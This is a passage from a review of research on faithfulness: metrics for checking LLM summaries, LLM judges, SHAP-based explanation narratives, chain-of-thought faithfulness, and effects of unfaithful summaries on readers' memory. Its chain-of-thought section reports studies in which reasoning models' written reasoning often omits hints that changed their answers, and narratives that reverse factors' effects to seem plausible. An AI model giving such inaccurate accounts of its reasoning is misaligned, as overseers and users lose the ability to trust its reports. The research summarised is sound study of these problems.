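The best average is less than two points above that of the year-old general model. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the six published systems with the highest averages scored only 64% to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. The claims in that test are whole summaries of several sentences, checked against full-length articles. GauntletScore did much better on them. It breaks a claim into parts, asks several models questions about each part, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it.

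GauntletScore's advantage over a single strong model is less clear. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it had a balanced accuracy of 80.0%, while the general-purpose frontier model that is one of its three components had 79.6% by itself. The difference was not statistically significant.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a checker makes. GauntletScore's other two components are fast commercial models, which accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. In a summary with 20 claims, two of them false, a checker with those rates would on average catch 1.3 of the false claims and wrongly flag two of the 18 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

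Scores depend heavily on the choice of model. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), they ranged from 48.5 for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 79.1 for OpenAI's o1 on the CNN and Daily Mail part of the benchmark. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's, which are far lower on some of the same datasets.

### What the human labels reward

All these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being right. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is, so its label should equal the lowest of its sentences' labels. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people label summaries this way in *Averaging Bias*. If one of a summary's three sentences is wrong, the lowest label is 0 and the average is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by overall impression may call the summary faithful.

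They had five open LLMs judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then correlated the human label for each summary with the lowest and the average sentence judgement. The average correlated more strongly with the human labels for all five LLMs on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. On the HaluEval summaries, for example, the largest LLM's correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest.

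LLM errors could explain the result, because one wrong judgement can change the lowest value completely but moves the average only a little. Zhang, Feng and Zhou therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and found error rates low enough for their method to work. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful although each of the five LLMs had flagged at least one sentence. In a sample from LLM-AggreFact that excluded CNN and Daily Mail, 22 of the 28 flagged sentences really were unfaithful.

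This seems to contradict the strike-out scoring reported in the SRLScore paper. Summary length may explain the difference. The two SRLScore examples come from XSum, where a mistake affects the only sentence in the summary, while Zhang, Feng and Zhou excluded one-sentence summaries from their main analysis. But they found signs of averaging within single sentences on two other datasets, so length may not fully explain it.

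Annotators' averaging matters for any ranking of metrics, because a metric that gives partial credit may agree with people better than a strict one by making the same mistake. But this averaging does not explain the low scores on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. All five LLMs flagged only 2% of the summaries there that people had labelled faithful, compared with 40% in the rest of LLM-AggreFact.

### LLM judges

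An LLM judge can also grade a whole summary in one step. The prompt contains the source, the summary, a definition of the quality to grade and a scale, usually from 1 to 5. G-Eval, a widely used method, takes the probabilities that the model gives to the five possible grades and computes the expected grade:

grade = Σ s × P(s), for s from 1 to 5.

If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to grade 3, 0.6 to grade 4 and 0.3 to grade 5, the result is 4.2.

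The improvement over older metrics is largest where those metrics were weakest. On the XSum summaries, SRLScore had a correlation of 0.20 with human ratings. G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.56 on the same summaries, according to figures that Bishop and colleagues reproduce. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, G-Eval reached 0.63, slightly below SRLScore's 0.67.

A single grade can still understate a serious error. In Xie and Ni's test, an LLM judge gave faithful summaries an average of 99 out of 100 and summaries with planted errors an average of 67. The judge separated the two groups, but 67 is generous for a summary that has a key name or number wrong. Xie and Ni's own correction system scores a summary by its most strongly contradicted claim, so true claims cannot make up for a false one.

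Grading each sentence separately should help with long summaries, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) tested ReFEree, which checks each sentence for four kinds of error, on LLM-written descriptions of computer code. On Python code, its correlation with human ratings was 0.50, compared with 0.43 for G-Eval and 0.41 for FActScore. Most of that gain came from also giving the judge the parts of the program that the code depends on. Without them, ReFEree's correlation fell to 0.43, the same as G-Eval's. The test also favoured ReFEree, because Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT plant errors of the same kinds that their method looks for.

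### The wording of the prompt

A reliable judge should give the same grade when someone rephrases its instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) with five LLMs on 12 datasets. They had another model write four paraphrases of each of a set of established judge prompts. For example, an instruction to judge whether a response was understandable became one to judge whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. Human raters confirmed that the versions described essentially the same task.

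When the judges ran five times with the same prompt, Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.89. Across paraphrases of the prompt, it fell to 0.24. People given the same paraphrased instructions had a kappa of 0.80. On SummEval, the ranking of the four LLMs under test differed in 40% of the comparisons between two wordings.

Some of this is less worrying for faithfulness, because the judges were most consistent when they graded groundedness (whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied). Their average kappa was 0.69, and one model, Kimi-K2.5, reached 0.90. On the three datasets where Subasic and colleagues could check, correlations with human ratings differed by no more than 0.02 between the default prompt and the best paraphrase. A judge may therefore be useful for averages over many texts even if its grade for one text depends on the prompt's wording.

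Subasic and colleagues recommend prompting the judge several times with different wordings and using the grade that more than half of the prompts produce. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.54 for a simple average to 0.63. But 41% of the texts that judges graded on a scale had no majority grade, and leaving those out makes the task easier. When they used the average grade for those texts instead, the advantage over simple averaging shrank on that dataset and disappeared on the other two.

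### Information that the grade leaves out

When a model grades a summary badly, the grade alone does not show whether the model missed a problem or detected it but did not use it. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, grade the 1,600 SummEval summaries. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it gave the grade. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which few are active at once, to find a few dozen features that differed between summaries that experts had rated high and low.

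Haldar and colleagues trained a probe on 1,280 summaries to predict the expert rating from those features, then tested it on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

| Quality | Gemma 3: grade | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: grade | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
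| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases. The exception is Gemma 3 on consistency, the quality closest to faithfulness, so the evidence on consistency is mixed. The striking result for fluency may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for text without formatting problems, and the SummEval summaries are all in lower case.

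The comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on expert ratings and the judge was not. When Haldar and colleagues also fitted a probe to the judge's own output, the gap in agreement narrowed but did not close. Their experiment shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses these features when grading or that a better prompt would make it do so.

### Human and model summaries under the same checks

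Claim-based metrics and LLM judges can also be used to compare human and machine writers. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries had an average lead of 0.04 to 0.13 over those of five LLMs when checked against both the source and the web. They also ran the same four claim-based metrics with only the source as evidence. The table gives the share of supported claims, averaged over the four metrics.

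| Source documents | Human | Average of five LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese literary texts | 0.84 | 0.78 | +0.06 |
| Groups of news articles | 0.82 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| Academic talks | 0.80 | 0.73 | +0.06 |
| EU legal texts | 0.85 | 0.79 | +0.06 |
| Research papers, summarised for general readers | 0.69 | 0.74 | −0.05 |

The last row is the exception noted earlier, where the human writers added background that is not in the paper. In the other four rows, the human lead does not depend on outside evidence.

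These scores are not error rates, because a checker that wrongly rejects a tenth of supported claims would give a flawless summary about 0.90. The same checker scored every writer, but it may make more mistakes on some writers than on others. Liu and colleagues also found that the human summaries used more varied vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely. If rewording makes support harder to recognise, the checkers probably scored the human writers too low, and the real gap is larger.

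LLM judges also rated the human summaries as more faithful. Liu and colleagues had each of the five LLMs judge all the others. Human summaries kept their lead over all five when the LLMs' grades for their own work were included, but by a smaller margin. Their lead over Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 0.49 points on a five-point scale without Claude's own grades and 0.26 with them. The judges' ranking on faithfulness agreed fairly well with that of human raters, with τ between 0.66 and 0.74.

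### The copied sentence

Every metric in this section can be satisfied by copying a sentence from the source, because a copied sentence is almost always faithful, whatever it is about. "A free ferry will carry walkers across while the bridge is shut" would get full marks from SRLScore, an entailment model, a question-answering metric and an LLM that checks claims. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their metric and others like it favour summaries that copy.

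Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how much copying helps. They took one summarisation model and changed how strongly it was discouraged from copying. For each copied run of *n* words, the program multiplied the probability of the summary by

λ(n) = 2^(−n²/h²),

where *h* is the length at which the probability halves. With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability, and a run of eight divides it by 16. Two separate runs of four only divide it by 4, so the penalty falls mainly on long copied passages. Using the inverse of λ rewards copying instead.

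Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged one random sentence from each summary. The table gives the results for the CNN and Daily Mail dataset. Abstractiveness is 100% minus a combined measure of the words and phrases that the summary shares with the source.

| Setting | Abstractiveness | Sentences judged faithful | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded | 9.7% | 94.8% | 66.5 |
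| No adjustment | 17.6% | 91.2% | 66.7 |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 72.5 |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 74.7 |

The same model became much less faithful as it reworded more. On a dataset of summaries of several news articles, the share of faithful sentences fell from 82.2% to 53.5%. A metric that ignores copying could therefore rank one system above another simply because the first rewords less.

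Dreyer and colleagues propose the adjusted score in the last column, which is (2 × faithfulness + abstractiveness) / 3. The setting with the most errors gets the highest adjusted score. This score may suit someone comparing how well systems paraphrase, but a doctor would prefer the copied summaries. It also doesn't penalize omissions. A program could thoroughly reword the ferry sentence, leave out the bridge closure, and still get a high adjusted score.

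Very short summaries can be faithful without being useful, so *TrueBrief* (2026) averages a faithfulness score with a completeness score from an LLM judge. Completeness measures how much of the key information the summary kept. The Eastmere article used earlier has four key facts: the closure, its start in March, its six-month length and the ferry. The copied ferry sentence has a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness of 0.25, so its average is 0.63. A copy of the article's opening sentence, which covers the closure and its start, has an average of 0.75.

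The average can also hide how a summary fails. A summary that covers three of the four key facts, but has no support for half of its claims, scores (0.50 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.63, the same as the ferry sentence. The ferry sentence would mislead a driver by leaving facts out, whereas this summary would do so by adding unsupported claims. Reporting support and coverage separately keeps that difference visible, and a content-weighting metric such as Corr-F could supply the coverage score wherever a good reference exists.

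## Faithful text and trustworthy explanations

A summary that passes the checks in the last section is faithful to its source. Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions also use "faithful" to describe an explanation that reports the actual reasons or computation behind a decision. Nobody can read a decision process and compare it with its explanation the way they can compare a source with its summary.

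An explanation can be faithful to its source text but not to the system it explains. Suppose one program decides on a loan, a second lists the factors behind the decision, and a large language model turns the list into a letter. The letter may match the list exactly even though the list is wrong about how the lending program works.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. A program trained to write explanations like the ones people give will produce convincing explanations whether or not they have anything to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the judge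 takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible case, because it has legal consequences.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning process. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting wrong answers, although the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning.

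They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the process and will therefore be wrong for some inputs. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or inputs.

### What there is to check

Language models now write at least three kinds of explanation, and they differ in what a reader or a program can compare them with.

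| Explanation | What it should match | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language account of a document | The document | Compare the claims with the document |
| Prose about the factors behind a model's decision | A list of factors that another program calculated | Compare the prose with the list, and test the list against the model |
| A language model's account of its own reasoning | The computation that produced the answer | Run experiments on the model, since there is no source text |

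The metrics for summaries apply directly to accounts of documents. They also suit prose that describes a list of factors, because the list serves as a short source document. Some developers use language models only to turn such lists into prose. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for explaining text classifiers, has a language model put importance scores into words. To avoid unfaithful answers, it does not ask the model why the classifier made its decision.

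A prompt for turning important passages into an explanation can cause information to be lost. The prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) forbids adding facts, but it also forbids mentioning scores and allows only one sentence, so the reader may learn which passages mattered but not how much.

### A loan decision and three faulty letters

The list of factors often comes from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe as the dominant method. For one decision, SHAP gives each factor a number that shows how far it moved the model's output, and in which direction. The program adds the factors in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes:

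SHAP value of a factor = average over all orders of (output with the factor added − output just before).

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants and approves those who score 0.55 or above. With no information about an applicant, the model gives the average score, 0.40. One applicant's scores are as follows.

| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| Income | 0.85 |
| Debts | 0.12 |
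| Income and debts | 0.51 |

Income raises the score by 0.45 if it comes before the debts and by 0.39 if it comes after them, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.42. Debts lower the score by 0.28 if they come before income and by 0.34 if they come after it, so their value is −0.31. If age always adds 0.05, the three values add up to 0.16, which takes the score from 0.40 to 0.56, and the bank approves the loan.

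A correct letter might read, "Your income was the strongest point in your application. Your debts counted against you. Your age helped slightly." Leaving out the debts would be an omission. Saying that the debts counted in the applicant's favour would be a substitution. Saying that a long history with the bank also helped would be an addition, because the list contains no such factor. Huidrom (2025) distinguishes these three error types in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, after combining earlier classifications.

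A simple fact-weighting score would weight each factor by its absolute SHAP value and measure how much of the total weight the letter covers. The weights total 0.42 + 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.78. The table compares this score with two other checks.

| Letter | Weighted coverage | Directions correct, among listed factors mentioned | Factors in the letter that are on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
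| Leaves out the debts | 0.60 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reverses the debts | 1.00 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Invents a factor | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

The weighted score catches only the omission. Corr-F would probably also miss the reversal, because "counted against you" and "counted in your favour" are on the same topic. It can ignore an unrelated addition too. A good reference letter would mention all three factors, so their content weights would be nearly equal, which is a problem because a correlation needs values that vary. The weights should therefore come from SHAP rather than a reference.

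Subtracting the weight of a reversed factor instead of adding it would fix one gap. The letter with the reversed debts would then score (0.42 − 0.31 + 0.05) / 0.78, or 0.21. Catching invented factors would still require a separate check of whether each factor in the letter is on the list.

Weighting by size can also give a letter a high score even if it omits a small factor that decided the case. A letter that leaves out age scores 0.94, but without the 0.05 from age, the applicant's score would have been 0.51 and the bank would have refused the loan. An applicant might have particular reason to ask about age.

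### Tests of narratives written from SHAP values

*How good is my story?* (2024) automated the comparison with the list. One language model writes a narrative from the SHAP values, and another extracts each factor's rank, its direction (the sign) and the person's value for it. A program then compares these with the original table. The narratives also contain assumptions that the table cannot confirm or refute. In one later example, a football team's fouls lowered its predicted chance of having the player of the match, and the narrative included the claim that the fouls probably reflected poor discipline.

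Van den Bulck and colleagues used this method on four datasets, covering credit, employment, school performance and law school admission. From each dataset, they took 100 people who had received an unfavourable decision because of the model's prediction, and had five language models explain each decision from its three most important factors. The table gives average percentages.

| Language model | Top factors mentioned | Direction correct | Rank correct | Value correct |
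|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| Mistral Large | 99.6 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 95.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 94.3 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 92.9 |

All five models mentioned nearly all the important factors, so a score based on coverage would hardly distinguish them. Their errors were mostly in direction and rank. GPT-4o mini mentioned 97% of the factors but got the direction wrong more than a quarter of the time. A second language model extracted this information from the narratives. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 narratives by hand and found its extractions fully correct for 94.

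The errors tended to make the narratives more plausible. In 86% of direction errors, the narrative presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, one to five years of work experience helped employees in every case where it was a leading factor, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, linking longer experience to stability and commitment. Women in the sample were about twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important factor to 37% of women and 70% of men.

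Some narratives also contained invented reasons. In a third of the school cases, all three top factors pointed towards passing, but two of the models described favourable factors as risks. One narrative described a student with no failed classes as having "faced challenges in the past". Although the prompt stated that the school's model had not used students' health, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health, compared with 2% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome.

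Checking and rewriting can remove most of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) deliberately started with the worst of four batches, which had 100 narratives about four factors each. Of these, 31 contained at least one error. On average, 95.8% of the directions and 99.0% of the values were correct, but each narrative has twelve details to get right, so small error rates affect many narratives. In the best set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the narratives using a program's report of which factors had errors. After two rounds, three narratives still had errors.

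He and Martens also tried two set-ups in which Claude received instructions for correcting each error, which left eight and nine faulty narratives. When another language model also suggested ways to make the text more coherent, the numbers rose to 25 and 28. The suggestions sometimes moved factors out of order to improve the flow, or reversed a factor's effect to fit common sense. In one of the original narratives, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the text presented it as a disadvantage, which was more plausible but wrong.

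A narrative can therefore be rated highly and still contain errors. *NEURON* (2026), which explains clinical predictions, reports a score of 0.81 for its narratives on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, against 0.56 for the raw SHAP values. Its narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP weight, the same share as the loan letter that leaves out age. Neither number measures whether the narratives gave the direction of each feature's effect correctly.

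Even good narratives may not help people use a prediction. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with two language models standing in for human readers. In one task, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time when they saw the data, the SHAP values and the forecaster's past accuracy, and 39.2% when they also saw a narrative, a difference well within chance.

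Across their five experiments, Lukassen and colleagues found that narratives made simulated readers more confident but no more accurate. Text with no useful content also raised confidence. Narratives made the simulated readers worse at noticing forecasts based on abnormal data. However, simulated readers are weak evidence about people, and the two models used as readers had also written the narratives.

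### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have no list of the factors that influenced the answer to compare it with, so they test it by changing something and observing the result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes three such tests: editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, making the model forget the knowledge behind one step, and planting a hint in the question to see whether the reasoning mentions it.

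*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which a model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study with the same kinds of hint had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

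The answers that users see may leave out more than the internal reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a keyword search found mentions of the hint in 87.5% of the models' internal reasoning but in only 28.6% of the visible answers. These figures are a rough guide, because a keyword match does not show whether the model admits to using the hint. The measured rate also depends on how the text is classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

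A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, extends the test to 30 models, including several released in 2026. All of them still followed some hints. They were more likely to acknowledge wrong hints than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from models solving the problem themselves on a second attempt, but it was still 19 points after excluding questions where this could have happened. The results again depended on the judge, as Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same texts.

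For many of the newest models, the experimenters could see only a summary of the reasoning, so both kinds of faithfulness matter. The summary has to be faithful to the reasoning text, and the reasoning text to the process. If a summary does not mention a hint, an outsider cannot tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summariser dropped it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint only when checking its answer at the end, so a mention does not show that the hint had any influence. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for hard problems and not as a report. On that view, an observer can learn a lot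 from a chain of thought that omits some influences, as long as the model needs it to solve the problem.

Other tests measure how much a particular idea or step mattered. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) finds which concepts in a question most affect a model's answers, then checks whether the model's explanations mention them. This resembles the coverage score for the loan letter, except that the weights come from experiments on the language model itself.

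Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They restarted a model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and defined the step's importance as the change in how often the model reached its original answer. In one solution, two steps began with the thought that there might be an error. One had no effect, and the other raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

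Du and colleagues had language models read solutions and pick out the important steps. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best achievable result. Training a model for this task helped much more with wrong solutions than with right ones. The solutions came from small models of at most eight billion parameters, and the larger of these often had a high chance of answering correctly before writing the first step. In such cases, the text that follows may have little effect on the answer, even if it sounds sensible.

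The most favourable evidence comes from using explanations to predict behaviour. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first would answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

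If explanations raise an observer's accuracy in predicting a model's answers from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the score is 0.33. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against a different test, which measures whether the model's answers are correct.

An explanation from the model itself helped predictors only slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, with scores of 0.36 and 0.32 for the top GPT-5 models. Most of the gain came from information that another model could also supply. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped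 the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Why trust depends on faithfulness

These results bear on an argument for caring about faithfulness at all, which has four steps.

1. Readers rely on explanations that they cannot check for themselves.
2. Their trust is warranted only if the text depends on the evidence, so that different evidence would have led to a different text.
3. An unfaithful statement does not depend on the evidence in the way that the reader supposes.
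4. Trust in that statement is therefore unwarranted, even if it happens to be true.

Most people who receive a decision from a machine cannot check it, though experts sometimes can. A loan applicant cannot inspect the bank's model, and the explanation may be their main means of contesting a refusal. In a user study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces, summaries of them and explanations written after the answer could all make wrong answers harder to detect. People familiar with a problem got the most help from the reasoning or its summary, while people who were unsure did best with text that gave the case both for and against the answer.

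The second step adapts a definition from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A person trusts a system to do something if they believe that it can and accept the risk that it will not. That trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which means that a change in what the system can do could change the trust. In the loan example, if the SHAP value of the debts changed from −0.31 to +0.31 and the letter still blamed the debts, a reader would have no good reason to believe the sentence blaming them, even in the original case where it is true.

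GPT-4o mini's narratives about work experience show how this could happen. It described short experience as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases where the opposite was true. The same sentences would have been correct if the company's model had counted short experience against people, and an employee could not have told the difference. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly explains that trust can be appropriate, in that it fits how reliable the system is, without being warranted.

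A correct answer does not show that the explanation given with it is faithful, either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was right. However, unfaithfulness in the final answer step was correlated with greater uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, because evidence about the writer can also support trust. People trust a good doctor's conclusions without following the reasoning. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people can judge a system by its observed behaviour on the kind of task they want it to do. If a program's letters had matched the list in 999 of 1,000 checks, a reader could reasonably trust the next one without checking it. But those checks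 measure faithfulness, so this track record supports the argument more than it undermines it. A track record of good lending decisions could justify trust in the decision, but not in the letter's account of it.

True additions are a related difficulty. If a summary of the Eastmere article correctly gives the year the bridge opened, which the article doesn't mention, the reader has learned something. The reader would be right to trust the date if the writer had looked it up, or if tests had shown that the program's additions were nearly always true. The argument therefore applies only to additions without such evidence. Most of the additions that Maynez and colleagues found in XSum summaries were wrong, so readers of those summaries had good reason to doubt them, though better models may deserve more trust.

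A faithful text can also repeat a mistake in its source. He and Martens assume, as most work on such narratives does, that the SHAP values describe the model correctly. SHAP values add up exactly to the model's output, but changing a factor may not have the effect they suggest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this by directly changing each of 116 features inside a language model and measuring the effect. For two kinds of classifier, SHAP's estimates of how much the features mattered correlated with the measured effects at only 0.26 and 0.28. Its estimates of their direction correlated at −0.05 and −0.16, neither significantly different from zero.

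Features inside a language model are a much harder case than income and debts in a loan model, so these figures do not apply to them directly. But they show that a letter can pass every check against its list and still mislead the applicant about the bank's model. This kind of trust requires both a sound source and text that is faithful to it.

The argument is harder to apply to omissions, because its third step concerns only statements that the text makes. In the letter that omits the debts, every sentence depends on the evidence in the right way. But the applicant could wrongly assume that the letter covers everything important, conclude that debts do not matter, and take out another loan. That assumption also needs a warrant, so an explanation should either meet a standard of completeness or state what it leaves out. Weighted coverage can help enforce this standard, but the weights have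 to reflect what the reader needs to know. With weights based only on size, the bank could leave age out of the letter and still score 0.94, even though age decided the case.

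## What unfaithful summaries do to the people who read them

The argument that trust depends on faithfulness assumes that readers rely on text they cannot check. Unfaithful summaries would matter less if people usually spotted and discounted them. Several experiments have tested whether they do, by giving people a wrong account of something they had already seen or read.

### A changed road sign

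Information people receive after an event can change their memory of it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a classic 1978 demonstration in which Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of an accident between a car and a pedestrian at a junction. They then gave some of them false information, describing a stop sign as a yield sign or the reverse. Those people did worse on later recognition tests, and the false information had more effect when people received it just before the test than immediately after the slides.

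Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, ran a similar experiment with AI-generated summaries. They used two animated clips of about 25 seconds, identical except for the road sign, in which a red car hits a pedestrian. They first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual and neutral account of at least 300 words, with nothing invented.

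Each of the 20 summaries of the clip contained between seven and 21 errors, and 19 never mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian. The summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. According to one summary, the pedestrian shifted position slightly but did not enter the road.

These figures are a poor guide to summaries of documents. The models had to recognise the collision in a video before they could report it, a step that summarising text does not require. The test also used only two clips and one prompt.

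The results of the second part of the study cover 328 people who each watched one of the clips. A day or two later, they read a summary of it and took a recognition test of 12 questions with two options each. The right road sign was chosen by 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary and 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%, so forgetting alone can't easily explain the lower figure, and some people must have taken the wrong sign from the summary. They remembered other details well, and 96.6% were right about whether the scene took place by day or by night.

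The 39-point gap is between an accurate summary and a wrong one, so it doesn't measure how much a wrong summary hurts compared with no summary. The accurate summary presumably named the right sign, which may have helped people who had forgotten it. People also read the summaries just before the test, when false information did the most damage in the 1978 experiments.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno also edited the AI-generated text for the misleading summaries, so that it described the sign from the other clip. The experiment shows what one small, plausible error can do, but not whether a summary that leaves out the collision would make people forget it. The answers alone also can't show whether people noticed the conflict. Some may have noticed it and trusted the text over their memory.

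### When the source is text

The effect also occurs with written text, not only video. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

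Misinformation may distort memory more when it comes up in conversation. MIT Media Lab researchers found that chatbots that slipped misinformation into a conversation produced significantly more false recollections than written misinformation did. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the chatbots also left people with fewer correct memories. The misinformation in that experiment was deliberate, as it was in the two studies of crash and police reports.

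A summary can also change what people do. In a study at the University of California, San Diego, language models changed the framing or sentiment of the source in 26% of summaries, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. The researchers then had 70 people read either product reviews or summaries of them, so those who read a summary had nothing to compare it with. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 83.7% would buy the product after reading a summary, compared with 52.3% after reading the reviews. But the researchers had looked for extreme cases, such as a negative review that became positive, so the difference shows the effect of the worst distortions, not of a typical summary.

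In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers saw both AI summaries and user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and said they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they influenced even people who had marked them as unhelpful.

The same influence helps readers when the summary is accurate. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated summaries of historical events with texts written by people. Readers of the AI summaries scored significantly higher on knowledge tests than readers of expert blog posts in one experiment and of Wikipedia articles in another. Because people learn from these summaries, errors in them matter more than they would if readers forgot what they read.

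### Error rates in an emergency department

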